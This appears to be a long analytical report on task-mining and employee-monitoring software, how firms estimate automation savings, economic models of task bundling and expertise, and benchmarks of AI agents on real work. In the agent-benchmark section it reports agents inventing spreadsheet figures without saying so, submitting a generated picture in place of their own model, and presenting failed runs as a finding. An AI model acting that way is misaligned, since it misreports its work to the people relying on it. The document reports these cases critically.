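Cutting one cost can also raise another. Dropping the half-minute check would save $88,000 a year, but if undetected errors then rose from 1% to 3%, they would cost an extra $132,000. Checking often takes longer than managers expect. *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'* (Hale, 2026) describes people who finish work faster with AI and then have to clean up after it.

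### How current products rank tasks

Mimica's *What is Task Mining?* (2026) describes a scoring engine that ranks tasks by time saved, ease of automation and return on investment, then suggests a technology for each, such as robotic process automation (RPA), software that extracts data from documents, or an AI agent. Employees first record their work for about a week, according to SAP's listing for the product, *Identify every process improvement opportunity in your organization*. Mimica calls its scoring metrics proprietary, so outsiders can't tell what success rate or cost of errors Mimica assumes.

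Scribe's Optimize product ranks opportunities by effort, impact and frequency. Scribe sorts its recommendations into six types and says most fall into four that do not need an agent: standardising a process, using a tool the firm already has, changing a tool's settings, and ordinary automation. At one food company, 300 to 400 supply-chain planners were losing 5 to 30 minutes whenever a remote session timed out. The remedy was to change the timeout setting, but an analyst looking only for tasks to automate might have built an agent to log the planners back in.

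Some of the findings in Scribe's other cases are small. At a produce distributor, the software found a workflow that took between 137 and just over 200 hours a year, and the finance director used this to justify a new company-wide business system to the board. At $40 an hour, the workflow costs roughly $5,500 to $8,000 a year, which is very little next to the price of most such systems, so a precise figure from a log can influence a board more than it should.

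Worktrace ranks workflows after watching for about a week, according to Upstarts Media's *She Helped Launch ChatGPT*. It gives the customer a file to upload to an agent builder, then watches the new agent work in the second week. Marble Cognition, a Munich start-up, supplies the agents itself. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Marble Cognition raises $3.75M for its AI agent workers* that these agents run repetitive work from end to end, with people involved in important decisions.

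HappyRobot's Surface is the only one of these products designed to question workers during the recording. An agent asks employees why they follow certain steps or how they resolve an exception, according to Europa Press' *Surface, la herramienta de HappyRobot para entender los procesos de la empresa* (2026). The answers could help a firm judge how hard a task is, which counts and timings don't show. HappyRobot announced the tool in November 2026 and is still testing it with a few customers.

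Skan AI sells one product that maps how a process moves between systems and teams, another that locates lost time and money, and a third that deploys AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Skan AI raises $63M to give AI agents a map* (2026) says the agents copy what a company's top performers do.

### What the products record and where the data goes

Skan AI's *How to Implement Privacy-First AI Process Observation for Sensitive Employee Data* and Scribe's *See every workflow across every app* describe safeguards that most of these companies offer in some form. The table gives the companies' own accounts.

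| Product | What it records | Where the data goes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skan AI | Screenshots | Raw images stay in the customer's environment; Skan AI's analytics platform receives the applications used, the order of steps and similar data, with tokens instead of names | Skan AI |
| Scribe Optimize | Steps in approved applications | Scribe hides participants' names by default and redacts sensitive information | Scribe |
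| Mimica | Clicks, keystrokes and application use | Software on the computer turns personal details into irreversible codes before upload | Mimica |
| Worktrace | Screen, clicks and applications | Software runs on the customer's computers, using models from OpenAI and others | Upstarts Media |
| Marble Cognition | Screenshots, clicks and keystrokes | Customers can review anonymised data before any AI model uses it, and can keep processing on their own systems | Wheatley |
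| Surface | Screen recordings that the employee can pause or stop | Software masks sensitive details before storage; recordings stay in the employer's own HappyRobot account | Europa Press |

These safeguards mostly limit what the vendor receives, and the employer may still hold much more. Dina (2026) reports in *Skan AI raises $63m to watch staff so agents can copy them* that Skan AI's software reads the images on the employee's machine and leaves them there. But Skan AI tells customers in its guide to keep raw screenshots within their "network perimeter", which could include a company server that managers can access.

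Replacing names with tokens doesn't make the data anonymous either. According to the same guide, an authorised person can reverse the tokens using a separate table, and patterns of behaviour can identify people in small teams or specialised roles. Celonis, which sells both process mining and task mining, advises customers to restrict access when a group has fewer than five users.

Vendors also say they study processes, not people. Garg writes in *How Skan AI Protects Privacy by Design* that Skan AI's software is not designed to "score, rank, or track individual employees". It's hard to see how the company can build agents that copy top performers without somebody comparing employees, even if those employees are identified only by tokens. Mimica says that individual performance data is neither its output nor its goal, but it sells a tool for keeping work in line with productivity benchmarks.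 One of Scribe's customers compared the workflows of its best sales representatives with those of weaker ones, and uses the results to coach the weaker ones in real time.

Firms have some choice over how much they record. ServiceNow says its task mining captures which application was active, the type of action and the time, but no screenshots or typed text. That should be enough to estimate N and t, though it would reveal less about how structured the inputs are.

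The data can also be useful to the vendor. Scribe's *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows the company to train its own AI models on clicks, keystrokes, field entries and screen content unless the user has opted out. Enterprise customers have separate contracts, so an employee can't tell from the public policy which rules apply to their recordings.

### Savings found and savings made

Many of the vendors' figures are for savings "identified", meaning hours that the software found but the customer may not have recovered. Mimica's *Discover every automation opportunity* advertises an average of $5 million in "cost savings opportunities found" in the first year. Mimica also reports that a large American insurer with 4,000 claims staff identified 800,000 hours of manual work for automation and saved $24 million. That is exactly $30 per identified hour, so the saving may simply be the hours multiplied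 by a wage. If so, like the $704,000 in the invoice example, it leaves out the costs of checking, failures, errors and building the automation.

In its most detailed case, Skan AI claims results from working agents. According to the company's figures in SiliconANGLE, its software recorded 11.2 million switches between applications or tasks among 1,500 finance staff at a large US bank and found $37 million of "operational friction". Agents built from the recordings then cut the cost per transaction by 32% and raised throughput by 41%, for annualised savings of $18 million, or $12,000 for each person observed. Dina stresses that all these numbers come from Skan AI.

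The 32% fall in cost per transaction and the 41% rise in throughput may be largely the same improvement counted twice. If throughput means the total number of transactions, a bank that handled 41% more of them for the same money would cut the cost of each by 29%. If both figures are accurate, total spending on these transactions would fall by only 4% (0.68 × 1.41 = 0.96). Most of the $18 million would then be the value of handling more work, not money the bank stopped spending. That can still be a benefit if the bank needed the extra work done.

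An independent test would need a comparison group. The bank could give the agents to some randomly chosen teams first, let similar teams carry on as before, and measure both groups before and after. Otherwise a busy quarter or a new form could account for part of the change. The evaluators would have to count checking time, licence fees and the build cost, and audit finished transactions from both groups for uncaught errors. They would also need to follow the teams for a full year, because an "annualised" figure is usually scaled up from a shorter period. Somebody other than Skan AI should choose the measures before the agents start and publish the result even if it is disappointing.

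Worktrace's profile at SSON, a trade network for managers of shared office services, claims about 99% accuracy and productivity gains of up to 90%, but cites no test of either. HappyRobot says it has no quantitative results yet. *Monitoring, Streamlining and Reorganizing Work with Digital Technology* (Christl, 2023) is an independent case study of process-mining software, from a project funded by Austria's chamber of labour. It examines how the software uses data on workers and doesn't test whether customers save money.

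Named customers mostly praise benefits other than savings. The technology chief of Mitie, a British facilities management group, credits Skan AI with "unprecedented operational visibility" and with helping the company introduce AI faster. An engineering director at ClearBank, a British clearing bank, says Mimica was easy to install. Forbes' *This $1.3 Billion AI Startup's Software Watches Employees As They Work* (2026) reports that the marketing software firm Klaviyo learned from Scribe that its sales staff spent hours switching between tools to research customers, a process it could automate in future. According to the article, the use of Scribe's guides to teach agents is still at an early stage.

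The head of AI at a financial technology company, speaking anonymously, told Upstarts Media that Worktrace met "initial friction" and that the company had to do some convincing before it could run the software. According to the executive, Worktrace then gave a clearer picture than the company's own process mining, and more quickly. Staff warmed to it once it began saving them time. The company hasn't cut any jobs as a result so far, because it has "more than enough work to take care of".

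## Does a list of automatable tasks show which jobs a firm can cut?

Each of the 40 invoice clerks spends two hours a day entering invoices and six hours on other work. If an agent took over the invoices, all 40 would still have six hours of work. The time saved would total 80 hours a day, the working day of ten people, but a manager who concluded from the task list that the firm could cut ten posts would be overlooking the clerks' other work.

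Ten posts is also too many, because in the earlier calculation clerks still spend half a minute checking each invoice and redo 15% of them. The agent therefore frees 2.9 minutes per invoice instead of four, which is 87 minutes a day for each clerk, or 7.25 posts across the department.

### What a firm can do with the freed hours

To turn those hours into lower payroll, the firm has to cut posts and share out the work of the people who leave. If any clerk can do any other clerk's remaining tasks, 33 clerks could manage by each taking on about 83 minutes a day of former colleagues' work. But if the 40 clerks sit in ten offices of four, each office gains only 5.8 hours a day, less than one post, and the firm can cut nobody without moving work between offices. It faces the same problem if some clerks deal with suppliers in a particular language, or if work piles up at the end of the month and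 the firm needs all 40 people then. If a tenth of the clerks leave each year anyway, the firm could cut seven posts without dismissals in a little under two years by not replacing them.

The firm could take on more work instead of cutting posts. The same 40 clerks could handle about 22% more if the firm had it. A growing company may, like the Worktrace customer that had too much work to cut anybody, but an accounts department in a shrinking company can't create more invoices to process.

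A firm can redeploy clerks only if it has vacancies they could fill after a reasonable amount of training. It also has to combine the freed time into usable blocks. Finding a new duty that fits into 87 minutes of everyone's day is easier than freeing seven people completely, but many duties don't fit into that time.

If nobody decides how to use the freed time, it will probably remain as slack. Slack has some value, since queues get shorter and clerks can cover for colleagues who are ill. But although the freed time is worth $510,400 a year at the clerks' wage, it doesn't reduce payroll, and the firm has spent $202,800 on building the agent and running it for a year. The first-year value of $241,600 calculated earlier therefore becomes money only if the firm cuts posts, avoids hiring or sells more.

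### Why removing one task changes the others

Adding up hours treats a job's tasks as separate. Economists' "exposure indices", which score occupations by how many of their tasks machines could do, often add up tasks in the same way. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) argues that such indices overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the paper's model, the quality of a job's output is found by multiplying together the quality of each task. If a clerk does three tasks perfectly and the fourth half as well, the whole result is half as good.

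The worker in the model has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the same hours on the remaining tasks and does them better. In an invented example, a clerk divides eight hours equally among four tasks, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. Quality starts at 1 for every task, and the day's output is worth $100. An agent does a task at quality 1 and costs $145 a day.

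| Tasks given to agents | Clerk's hours per remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Value of the day's output | Value after paying for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | $237 | $92 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | $400 | $110 |

A firm that tried one agent would lose $8 a day and give up, though it would gain $10 a day with two. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption. It means a firm can automate nothing for years while agents steadily improve, then automate several tasks at once.

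A poor agent can also outweigh the clerk's improvement on the other tasks. If the agent's quality were 0.4 instead of 1, the clerk would do every other task a third better, but automating one task would still reduce output to $95, even if the agent cost nothing.

The model also implies that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because the tasks left to people become the bottleneck and each hour spent on them is worth more. A manager who values the clerks' freed time at their current wage leaves out this increase.

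How much this matters depends on whether extra time improves the remaining work. A clerk with another hour for disputed invoices may recover money that the firm would have lost, but another hour of filing doesn't make the files any better, so the manager's sum is closer to the truth for work like filing. Even where extra time improves the work, if customers will pay for only a limited amount of it, the firm can produce that amount with fewer clerks, and the higher productivity in the model becomes an argument for cutting jobs.

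Such dependence can delay automation for decades, as it did in telephone switching. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T, the largest American firm for most of the twentieth century, took so long to automate the work of its operators, who once made up more than half of its workforce. According to the paper, mechanical switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s and then needed decades to finish. Nearly every other activity in the business depended on how operators connected calls, so the company couldn't automate that task and leave the rest unchanged. AT&T did eventually replace the operators, so the dependence between tasks delayed the job losses but didn't prevent them.

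### Losing easy tasks and losing expert ones

Two occupations can lose the same share of their working day to automation, with opposite effects on pay and employment. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, attribute this to the skill that the remaining tasks require. If automation removes the easy parts of a job, fewer people qualify for the harder work that remains, and those who do can command higher pay. If it removes the expert parts, more people can do what is left, so pay falls and employment can grow. They found both patterns in data on occupations.

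Their leading example is close to the invoice department. They predict that automation should raise accounting clerks' wages and reduce their number, but lower inventory clerks' wages and increase their number, because a task can be among the easier ones in one occupation and among the most expert in another. American bookkeepers and accounting clerks fit the prediction. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over many of their tasks, their employment fell by a third and their real hourly wages rose by nearly 40%, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*.

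Lecture slides from MIT Economics (2026) use an occupation that loses 25% of its tasks to show that the percentage alone doesn't determine what happens to pay or employment. The effect also depends on which tasks were lost. If clerks spend two hours of an eight-hour day on invoices, also 25%, an interaction log records that time but doesn't measure how much skill the other six hours take.

Data entry is probably the easy part of the invoice clerks' work. They might spend the remaining six hours arguing with suppliers about prices or tracing missing payments. A firm that picked seven people to dismiss by how slowly they enter invoices would be judging them on a skill it no longer needs. It could lose its best negotiators and have to pay more to replace them.

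The two theories partly conflict. In Gans and Goldfarb's theory, the remaining work becomes more valuable because it is the bottleneck, which is good for whoever does it. Autor and Thompson add the condition that these workers must be hard to replace. If the bottleneck is carrying boxes or reading out a script, output per worker can rise while wages fall, because plenty of newcomers can do the job. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes the automation of expert tasks as raising productivity and tending to lower wages.

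Neither theory implies that jobs are safe. The number of bookkeepers fell by a third, although those who stayed earned more. That decline averaged about 1% a year, which an occupation can absorb through retirements and unfilled vacancies. By contrast, cutting seven of 40 clerks would reduce their number by 17.5% at once.

### How well agents do whole pieces of work

All of this assumes that some tasks stay with people. If agents could do the whole job, the firm wouldn't need to regroup tasks, so evidence on how well agents handle longer pieces of work matters more here than evidence that they can complete a single form.

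In their 2025 study, which tested task mining on recordings of freelancers, Wang and colleagues also gave the same 16 tasks to four AI agents. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and a program checked each result at several stages. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. Their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. On the tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time.

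The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, against $0.94 and $2.39 for the two OpenHands versions. These averages include tasks that the agents failed and leave out the cost of finding the failures, which could be high. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills put plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without mentioning it, so a manager who checked only that the spreadsheet existed would have counted the task as a success. Another couldn't extract figures from the company reports it had received, so it looked for reports on the web instead.

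Freelancers in Wang and colleagues' study could use AI tools if they wanted. Those who handed over single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and repair the results. The slowdown figure is based on only about three recordings, since about a quarter of the 48 involved AI and a quarter of those involved handing over everything. Wang and colleagues also suspect that less expert freelancers were more likely to hand over the whole task. In a separate trial, the AI agent Manus failed a data-analysis task because it couldn't find the files. When a person collected the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than the person working alone, so the time saved on this one task still depended on a person.

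These models are now old. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests newer ones on commissioned work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects that freelancers had sold on the platform Upwork, such as designing a building or producing an advertisement. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Three human evaluators compare each agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equally good. If so, the project counts as automated.

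When the benchmark came out in late 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's own comparison put its successor, Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, against 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports these figures in *The Looming Labor Cliff* and takes the trend as a warning to governments and employers, but notes that 41.3% isn't the share of jobs AI will remove. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks the gain alone shows that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible.

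In the July findings, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only a few minutes to finish other jobs that would take a person hours. The time an employee spends on a task, which an interaction log measures well, is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

Using an AI model to grade the agents also inflated the results. Human evaluators accepted 8.33% of Opus 4.8's projects and 6.25% of GPT-5.5's, while an automated judge accepted 18.8% and 17.9%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model, and a reviewer had to open the model to notice. A firm that let one AI system approve another's work could easily count two or three times as many successes as its customers would.

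The evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, while half of the projects had cost $200 or less when a person did them. Most projects stayed under the cap, but on long ones the agent's saving may be smaller than the 90% or more that Wang and colleagues found.

The index leaves out projects that need direct contact with clients, such as customer service, and each project comes with a written brief and all the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on tests like this wouldn't imply that AI could automate a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are too self-contained. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick puts Fable 5.2 close to the level of most human experts on most intellectual tasks that people do with computers, but he also points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that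 using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work, which is closer to testing them on a job. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards Epoch uses for its staff, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The leading models scored 65%.

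Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, limited the length of answers so tightly in one experiment that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models it was testing.

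*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found in the November round that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor's work on analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in about a month.

Part of the reason no model passes any task is that Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. As the invoice example would lead one to expect, an agent took over part of several people's work, and they kept the rest.

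If agents keep improving at this pace, the model of linked tasks is less reassuring than it first seems. While one essential step still needs a person, the firm has a reason to keep that person and may even value the work more. Once an agent can do that last step acceptably, the firm no longer has that reason to keep anyone in the job. A firm might therefore automate tasks for several years with few job cuts, then suddenly make a large one, and it would have little warning from its earlier experience.

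### Have employers chosen layoffs from monitoring data?

It would take a document or testimony to show that managers used interaction logs or task-mining results to decide which jobs to cut. Such evidence would be unusual, because companies seldom publish how they select people for redundancy, and a vendor has little reason to advertise that its software led to job losses at a customer.

The vendors' cases don't provide that evidence. Mimica and Skan AI report their customers' savings in hours and dollars, which could represent dismissals, unfilled vacancies or time that went to other work. The only customer quoted on job cuts, which used Worktrace, reports none.

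Monitoring has led to dismissals of individual employees. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to look busy. But the bank was punishing conduct, and it could still hire other people for the same jobs. Cutting a job because an agent can do the work is a different decision, and it should depend on evidence about the work rather than the employee's conduct.

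Layoffs announced alongside large investments in AI are weak evidence as well. A company may cut payroll to help pay for data centres without having automated anything the dismissed people did. It may also have hired too many people, or expect gains from AI that it hasn't yet achieved. Meta recorded its US employees' computer use and laid off staff in the same year, 2026, but the timing alone doesn't show that the recordings determined who left.

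Some employers have announced job cuts and then found that they still needed the people. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union said that calls were rising and that managers were having to help answer them. The bank reversed the cuts within weeks and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant.

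## What does the record of computer activity leave out?

A firm can misjudge a job even from an accurate log, because much of the work produces no clicks or keystrokes. The invoice clerk's log ended with four minutes and nine seconds of idle time. The log would contain the same line whether the clerk had gone for coffee or had phoned the supplier to ask why invoice 4471 came to more than the order.

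### Work that leaves no clicks

Carol Kraemer, a finance executive, worked at $200 an hour for ESW Capital, a Texas group of software companies that paid staff only for the minutes when its software detected work. Kantor and Sundaram (2022) report in *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score*, a New York Times investigation, that the software did not register sums on paper, reading printouts or thinking, and that she had to seek approval to count them as "manual time". It often missed the time she spent mentoring her staff of more than a dozen, too. She said she had to spend 55 or 60 hours at the computer to have 40 counted, so by her estimate the software left out between a quarter and a third of her working time.

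The record also leaves out conversations. At UnitedHealth, an American health company, laptops marked social workers as idle while they counselled patients in drug treatment. An employee who worked on insurance letters said managers reminded staff to jiggle the mouse during meetings and training.

Task-mining software can miss a conversation and split the task it was part of. *cotomi Act* (2026), an agent that learns by watching people use a web browser, treats a long enough pause as the end of a task. If a clerk phones a supplier halfway through an invoice, similar software could record the invoice as two tasks and leave out the call, in which the clerk learned what amount to enter.

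Help given to colleagues is even harder to find in a log, because the benefit appears in someone else's work. *Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project* (Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg, 1994) describes a large law firm where one attorney kept hundreds of model contracts in a filing cabinet. Colleagues would ask which one suited their deal, and the attorney would recommend one and explain why, for instance that it protected the lender well. Junior attorneys learned about other parts of the deal from these conversations. An interaction log would show the colleague opening a contract and editing it, but no activity by the attorney who chose it.

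A log can also record how long something took without recording why. Lannie Duong, the pharmacist whose employer questioned the length of her appointments, often needed interpreters for patients who spoke little English (Bussewitz, 2026, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*).

### Why a record of actions is not a record of judgement

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A good driver, for example, could not write down everything that driving involves. Knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. The economist David Autor, in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), argues that it explains much of the history of computerisation, because programmers could write rules only for work that somebody could describe.

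Recording computer activity means workers don't have to describe what they do, but the log holds the result of a decision and often nothing about how the worker reached it. In the law firm's litigation department, for example, temporary workers, many of them graduates, built a database of the paper documents in each lawsuit. A senior attorney told the researchers that the firm should ideally "hire chimpanzees" to type in the sender, recipient and date.

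Blomberg and colleagues observed that a coder with a box of loose papers first had to decide where one document ended and the next began. Paper clips were an unreliable guide, so the coder had to understand each page well enough to tell. If someone had written an agreement on one day, signed it on another and faxed it on a third, the coder also had to choose the date that would help a lawyer searching for it later. An interaction log would show the coder typing a date into a field, but not how they chose it.

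Any procedure can be built from ordered steps, repetition, and choices between alternatives. In the newest task-mining research, Jiang and colleagues describe tasks using only the first two, because a recording shows the path the worker took and usually nothing about the alternatives the worker rejected.

More recordings help only if the reason for a choice appeared on the screen. Suppose clerks approve any invoice within 2% of the order and query the rest. An AI model could infer that rule from enough examples even if no clerk had stated it, so recordings can capture some tacit knowledge. But if a clerk approves an invoice 5% above the order because the supplier explained the increase by phone, more recordings of approvals won't include that explanation. An agent that learned from them might start approving overcharges.

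### What a week of recording misses

Mimica and Worktrace both record for about a week. A task done on one working day in 21, such as a month-end reconciliation, has about a 24% chance (5/21) of falling within a five-day recording.

The more times a task is done during monitoring, the more likely the record is to include its exceptions. A clerk who enters 30 invoices a day enters 150 in a five-day week of monitoring. If one invoice in 200 needs special handling, the chance that none of the 150 does is (199/200)¹⁵⁰, or 47%. This assumes that exceptions occur at random. If they come in bunches, the chance of missing them is higher.

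| Event | Chance that one clerk's 5-day recording includes it | Chance for a 20-day recording |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly task (one working day in 21) | 24% | 95% |
| Quarterly task (one in 63) | 8% | 32% |
| Yearly task (one in 252) | 2% | 8% |
| Exception in one run out of 200 | 53% | 95% |
| Exception in one run out of 1,000 | 14% | 45% |

Recording more people solves only part of the problem. All 40 clerks together would enter 6,000 invoices in the week and would meet the one-in-200 exception about 30 times on average. The chance of catching the month-end task would still be 24%, because every clerk's recording would cover the same five days. If clerks pass awkward invoices to one experienced colleague, their logs would show only a forwarded email. Thirty cases in 6,000 is also only 0.5%, well below the 10% threshold that Leno and colleagues used in their tests to decide whether a pattern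 counts as a routine.

The tasks that look misleadingly simple in a short recording are therefore mostly frequent, regular ones with rare, expensive exceptions. In invoice entry, for example, the one-in-200 exception would come up 1,320 times a year. If an agent mishandled every one, and each mistake cost more than about $183 on top of the errors already counted, the losses would exceed the first-year value of $241,600. Payroll can look simple in any week outside the end of the tax year, and complaints handling can look simple if staff settle the complaint by phone and then type two lines about it.

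### Activity is not output

Even a complete log of activity wouldn't measure what the activity achieved. Allina Health, a Minnesota nonprofit, gave its hospice chaplains as little as one "productivity point" for visiting a dying patient, and one and three-quarters for taking part in a funeral. One chaplain told Kantor and Sundaram about sometimes looking in on a sleeping patient and speaking to the nurse, which counted as a visit. That chaplain and another resigned. Allina called the project a success, saying that workloads were better balanced and patient satisfaction scores had risen.

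Former supervisors who used ESW's software said it had exposed people who played video games, used bots to imitate typing or passed their work to cheaper subcontractors. A former division head said it let managers judge results instead of impressions. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, collected comments on monitoring for its report *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024). According to the technology news site The Stack, 16 contributors said monitoring raises productivity, nine disagreed, and 31 warned that the measures can be incomplete or inaccurate, partly because some work happens offline. These are opinions, many from groups with a stake in the answer.

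Some companies had already scaled back their monitoring by the time the New York Times published its investigation. Crossover, the firm that managed ESW's workers, stopped taking webcam photographs by default after complaints, according to one of the software's creators. It also settled a lawsuit by Kraemer over unpaid wages for an undisclosed sum. Amazon dropped the term "time off task" for pauses in its warehouses and told managers to look only into idle periods longer than 15 minutes, though it still calculated each worker's pace.

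In software development, recorded activity can grow much faster than output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, including agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. A manager who measured the gain by commits would have put it at six times the increase in releases.

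Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing the code. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. A low value means that extra code is a poor substitute for reviewing time. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows the effect:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

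Here Y is finished output, A is the amount of code and H is human effort on the later stage, all starting at 1. The exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If code rises to 2.8 times its starting level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code it would rise by only 26%.

Reviewing code is mostly reading, so it produces few keystrokes. Activity records would therefore give the least weight to the stage that was holding up releases. The study could measure software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and it leaves out most software that companies write for internal use.

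### Whose work gets recorded

The choice of whom to record affects which tasks the software can find. The vendors' published cases feature claims handlers, supply-chain planners and finance staff, and Leno and colleagues recorded form-filling. Recording people who spend their day in forms and spreadsheets will turn up tasks of that kind.

When Blomberg and colleagues observed attorneys at the law firm, they found plenty of tedious work there too, which the attorneys ruefully accepted once they noticed it. Some walked the corridors asking whether anyone had drafted a similar contract. The firm still thought of routine work as something done in the coding room, which the attorneys seldom saw. If the firm had recorded only the coders' computer activity, the log would have confirmed this view.

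Status also affects what the technology is used for. Blomberg and colleagues observed that efforts to replace labour usually start at the bottom of an organisation, and that the same technology becomes an "intelligent assistant" as those efforts reach people with more power to resist. *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) describes the line between visible and invisible work as negotiated. Clerks have less say in that negotiation than attorneys do.

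The sample of recorded workers may also be unrepresentative. Two researchers interviewed for GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025) warned that productivity benchmarks may rest on groups with too few older workers, women or workers with disabilities. If a firm recorded only its quickest clerks, who took three minutes per invoice instead of four, its estimate of the gain from automating each invoice would fall from $1.48 to $0.92. *cotomi Act* leaves recording off until the user agrees, which is fairer to workers, but those who volunteer may not be typical of the workforce.

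### Filling the gaps

The simplest remedy is to record for longer. Recording for 20 days instead of five would raise the chance of catching a monthly task to 95%. If every clerk takes part in the month-end work, a firm could get the same coverage without collecting more data by recording ten clerks a week for four weeks instead of all 40 at once. Either schedule would still often miss quarterly and yearly tasks, and recording for even longer would not capture phone calls.

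Some employers are recording more kinds of communication. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI collect the information, including from meetings and Slack chats. A transcript of the clerk's call to the supplier could supply the missing reason for a payment, but it would also include everything else they said.

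Interviews can show why employees work as they do without the firm recording every conversation, but it matters whom the firm interviews. At the law firm, the senior attorney's account of coding was wrong, and the researchers learned what the job involved by watching the coders and talking to their supervisor. HappyRobot's Surface combines interviews with recording, but there are still no results from it. The researchers tried a gentler form of recording with the attorney who had the filing cabinet. They left a video camera in the office for the attorney to switch on when using the files. The attorney began talking to the camera, making complaints and requesting new features, and the researchers changed their prototype in response.

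Some evidence also supports letting workers correct the finished description. The Melbourne employee who checked the routines found by Leno and colleagues could say whether they were right, which couldn't be learned from the log. But a right to correct the record is of little use if making corrections takes too much time or managers discourage it. ESW let staff claim pay for offline work, but employees said managers did not always encourage them to. The UnitedHealth social workers spent hours each week assembling alternative records and struggled to keep up without neglecting core parts of their job.

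None of this is a controlled test, which would require a firm to map the same work with and without the workers' corrections and see which version led to fewer failed automations. The law firm is only one case, though a telling one. While the researchers were there, management considered closing the coding room and sending the documents to the Philippines, and asked the researchers not to tell the supervisor. Without revealing the plan, the researchers went over their description of the work with the supervisor before presenting it to the firm, and could only hope that it had some influence. The coders had found a saving of their own by entering codes straight into the database instead of writing them on forms first. They also rebutted outside companies' claims to do equally accurate work for much less, and the coding room was still open when Blomberg and colleagues wrote up the project.

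## How do workers behave when the record may be used to replace them?

Workers who know what a recording is for can change what goes into it. They have reason to produce more activity if managers will judge them on it, and to show less of how they do the job if it may help to replace them. An employer who uses one log for both purposes gives them reason to do both.

### Looking busy

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Mouse movement is a reasonable sign that someone is at work as long as nothing depends on it. Once pay or standing depends on it, a worker can buy a mouse jiggler, a cheap device or program that keeps the pointer moving. The Wells Fargo dismissals in 2024 were over similar faking of keyboard activity.

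Such tricks spoil an activity score more than they spoil a list of tasks. A jiggler adds pointer movements that touch no button or field, so task-mining software would probably discard them. Changes that people make to their real work are harder to filter out.

Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes doing gig work for a company that trains AI. The company required tracking software that counted mouse movement as work, and anyone who scored below 65% risked losing access to jobs. Salomons habitually moved the mouse while reading and between typed sentences, and stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching videos, because they would lower the score however good the work was. This is one person's account, but in this case the score led a worker to avoid the tasks that most needed the careful attention the company was paying for.

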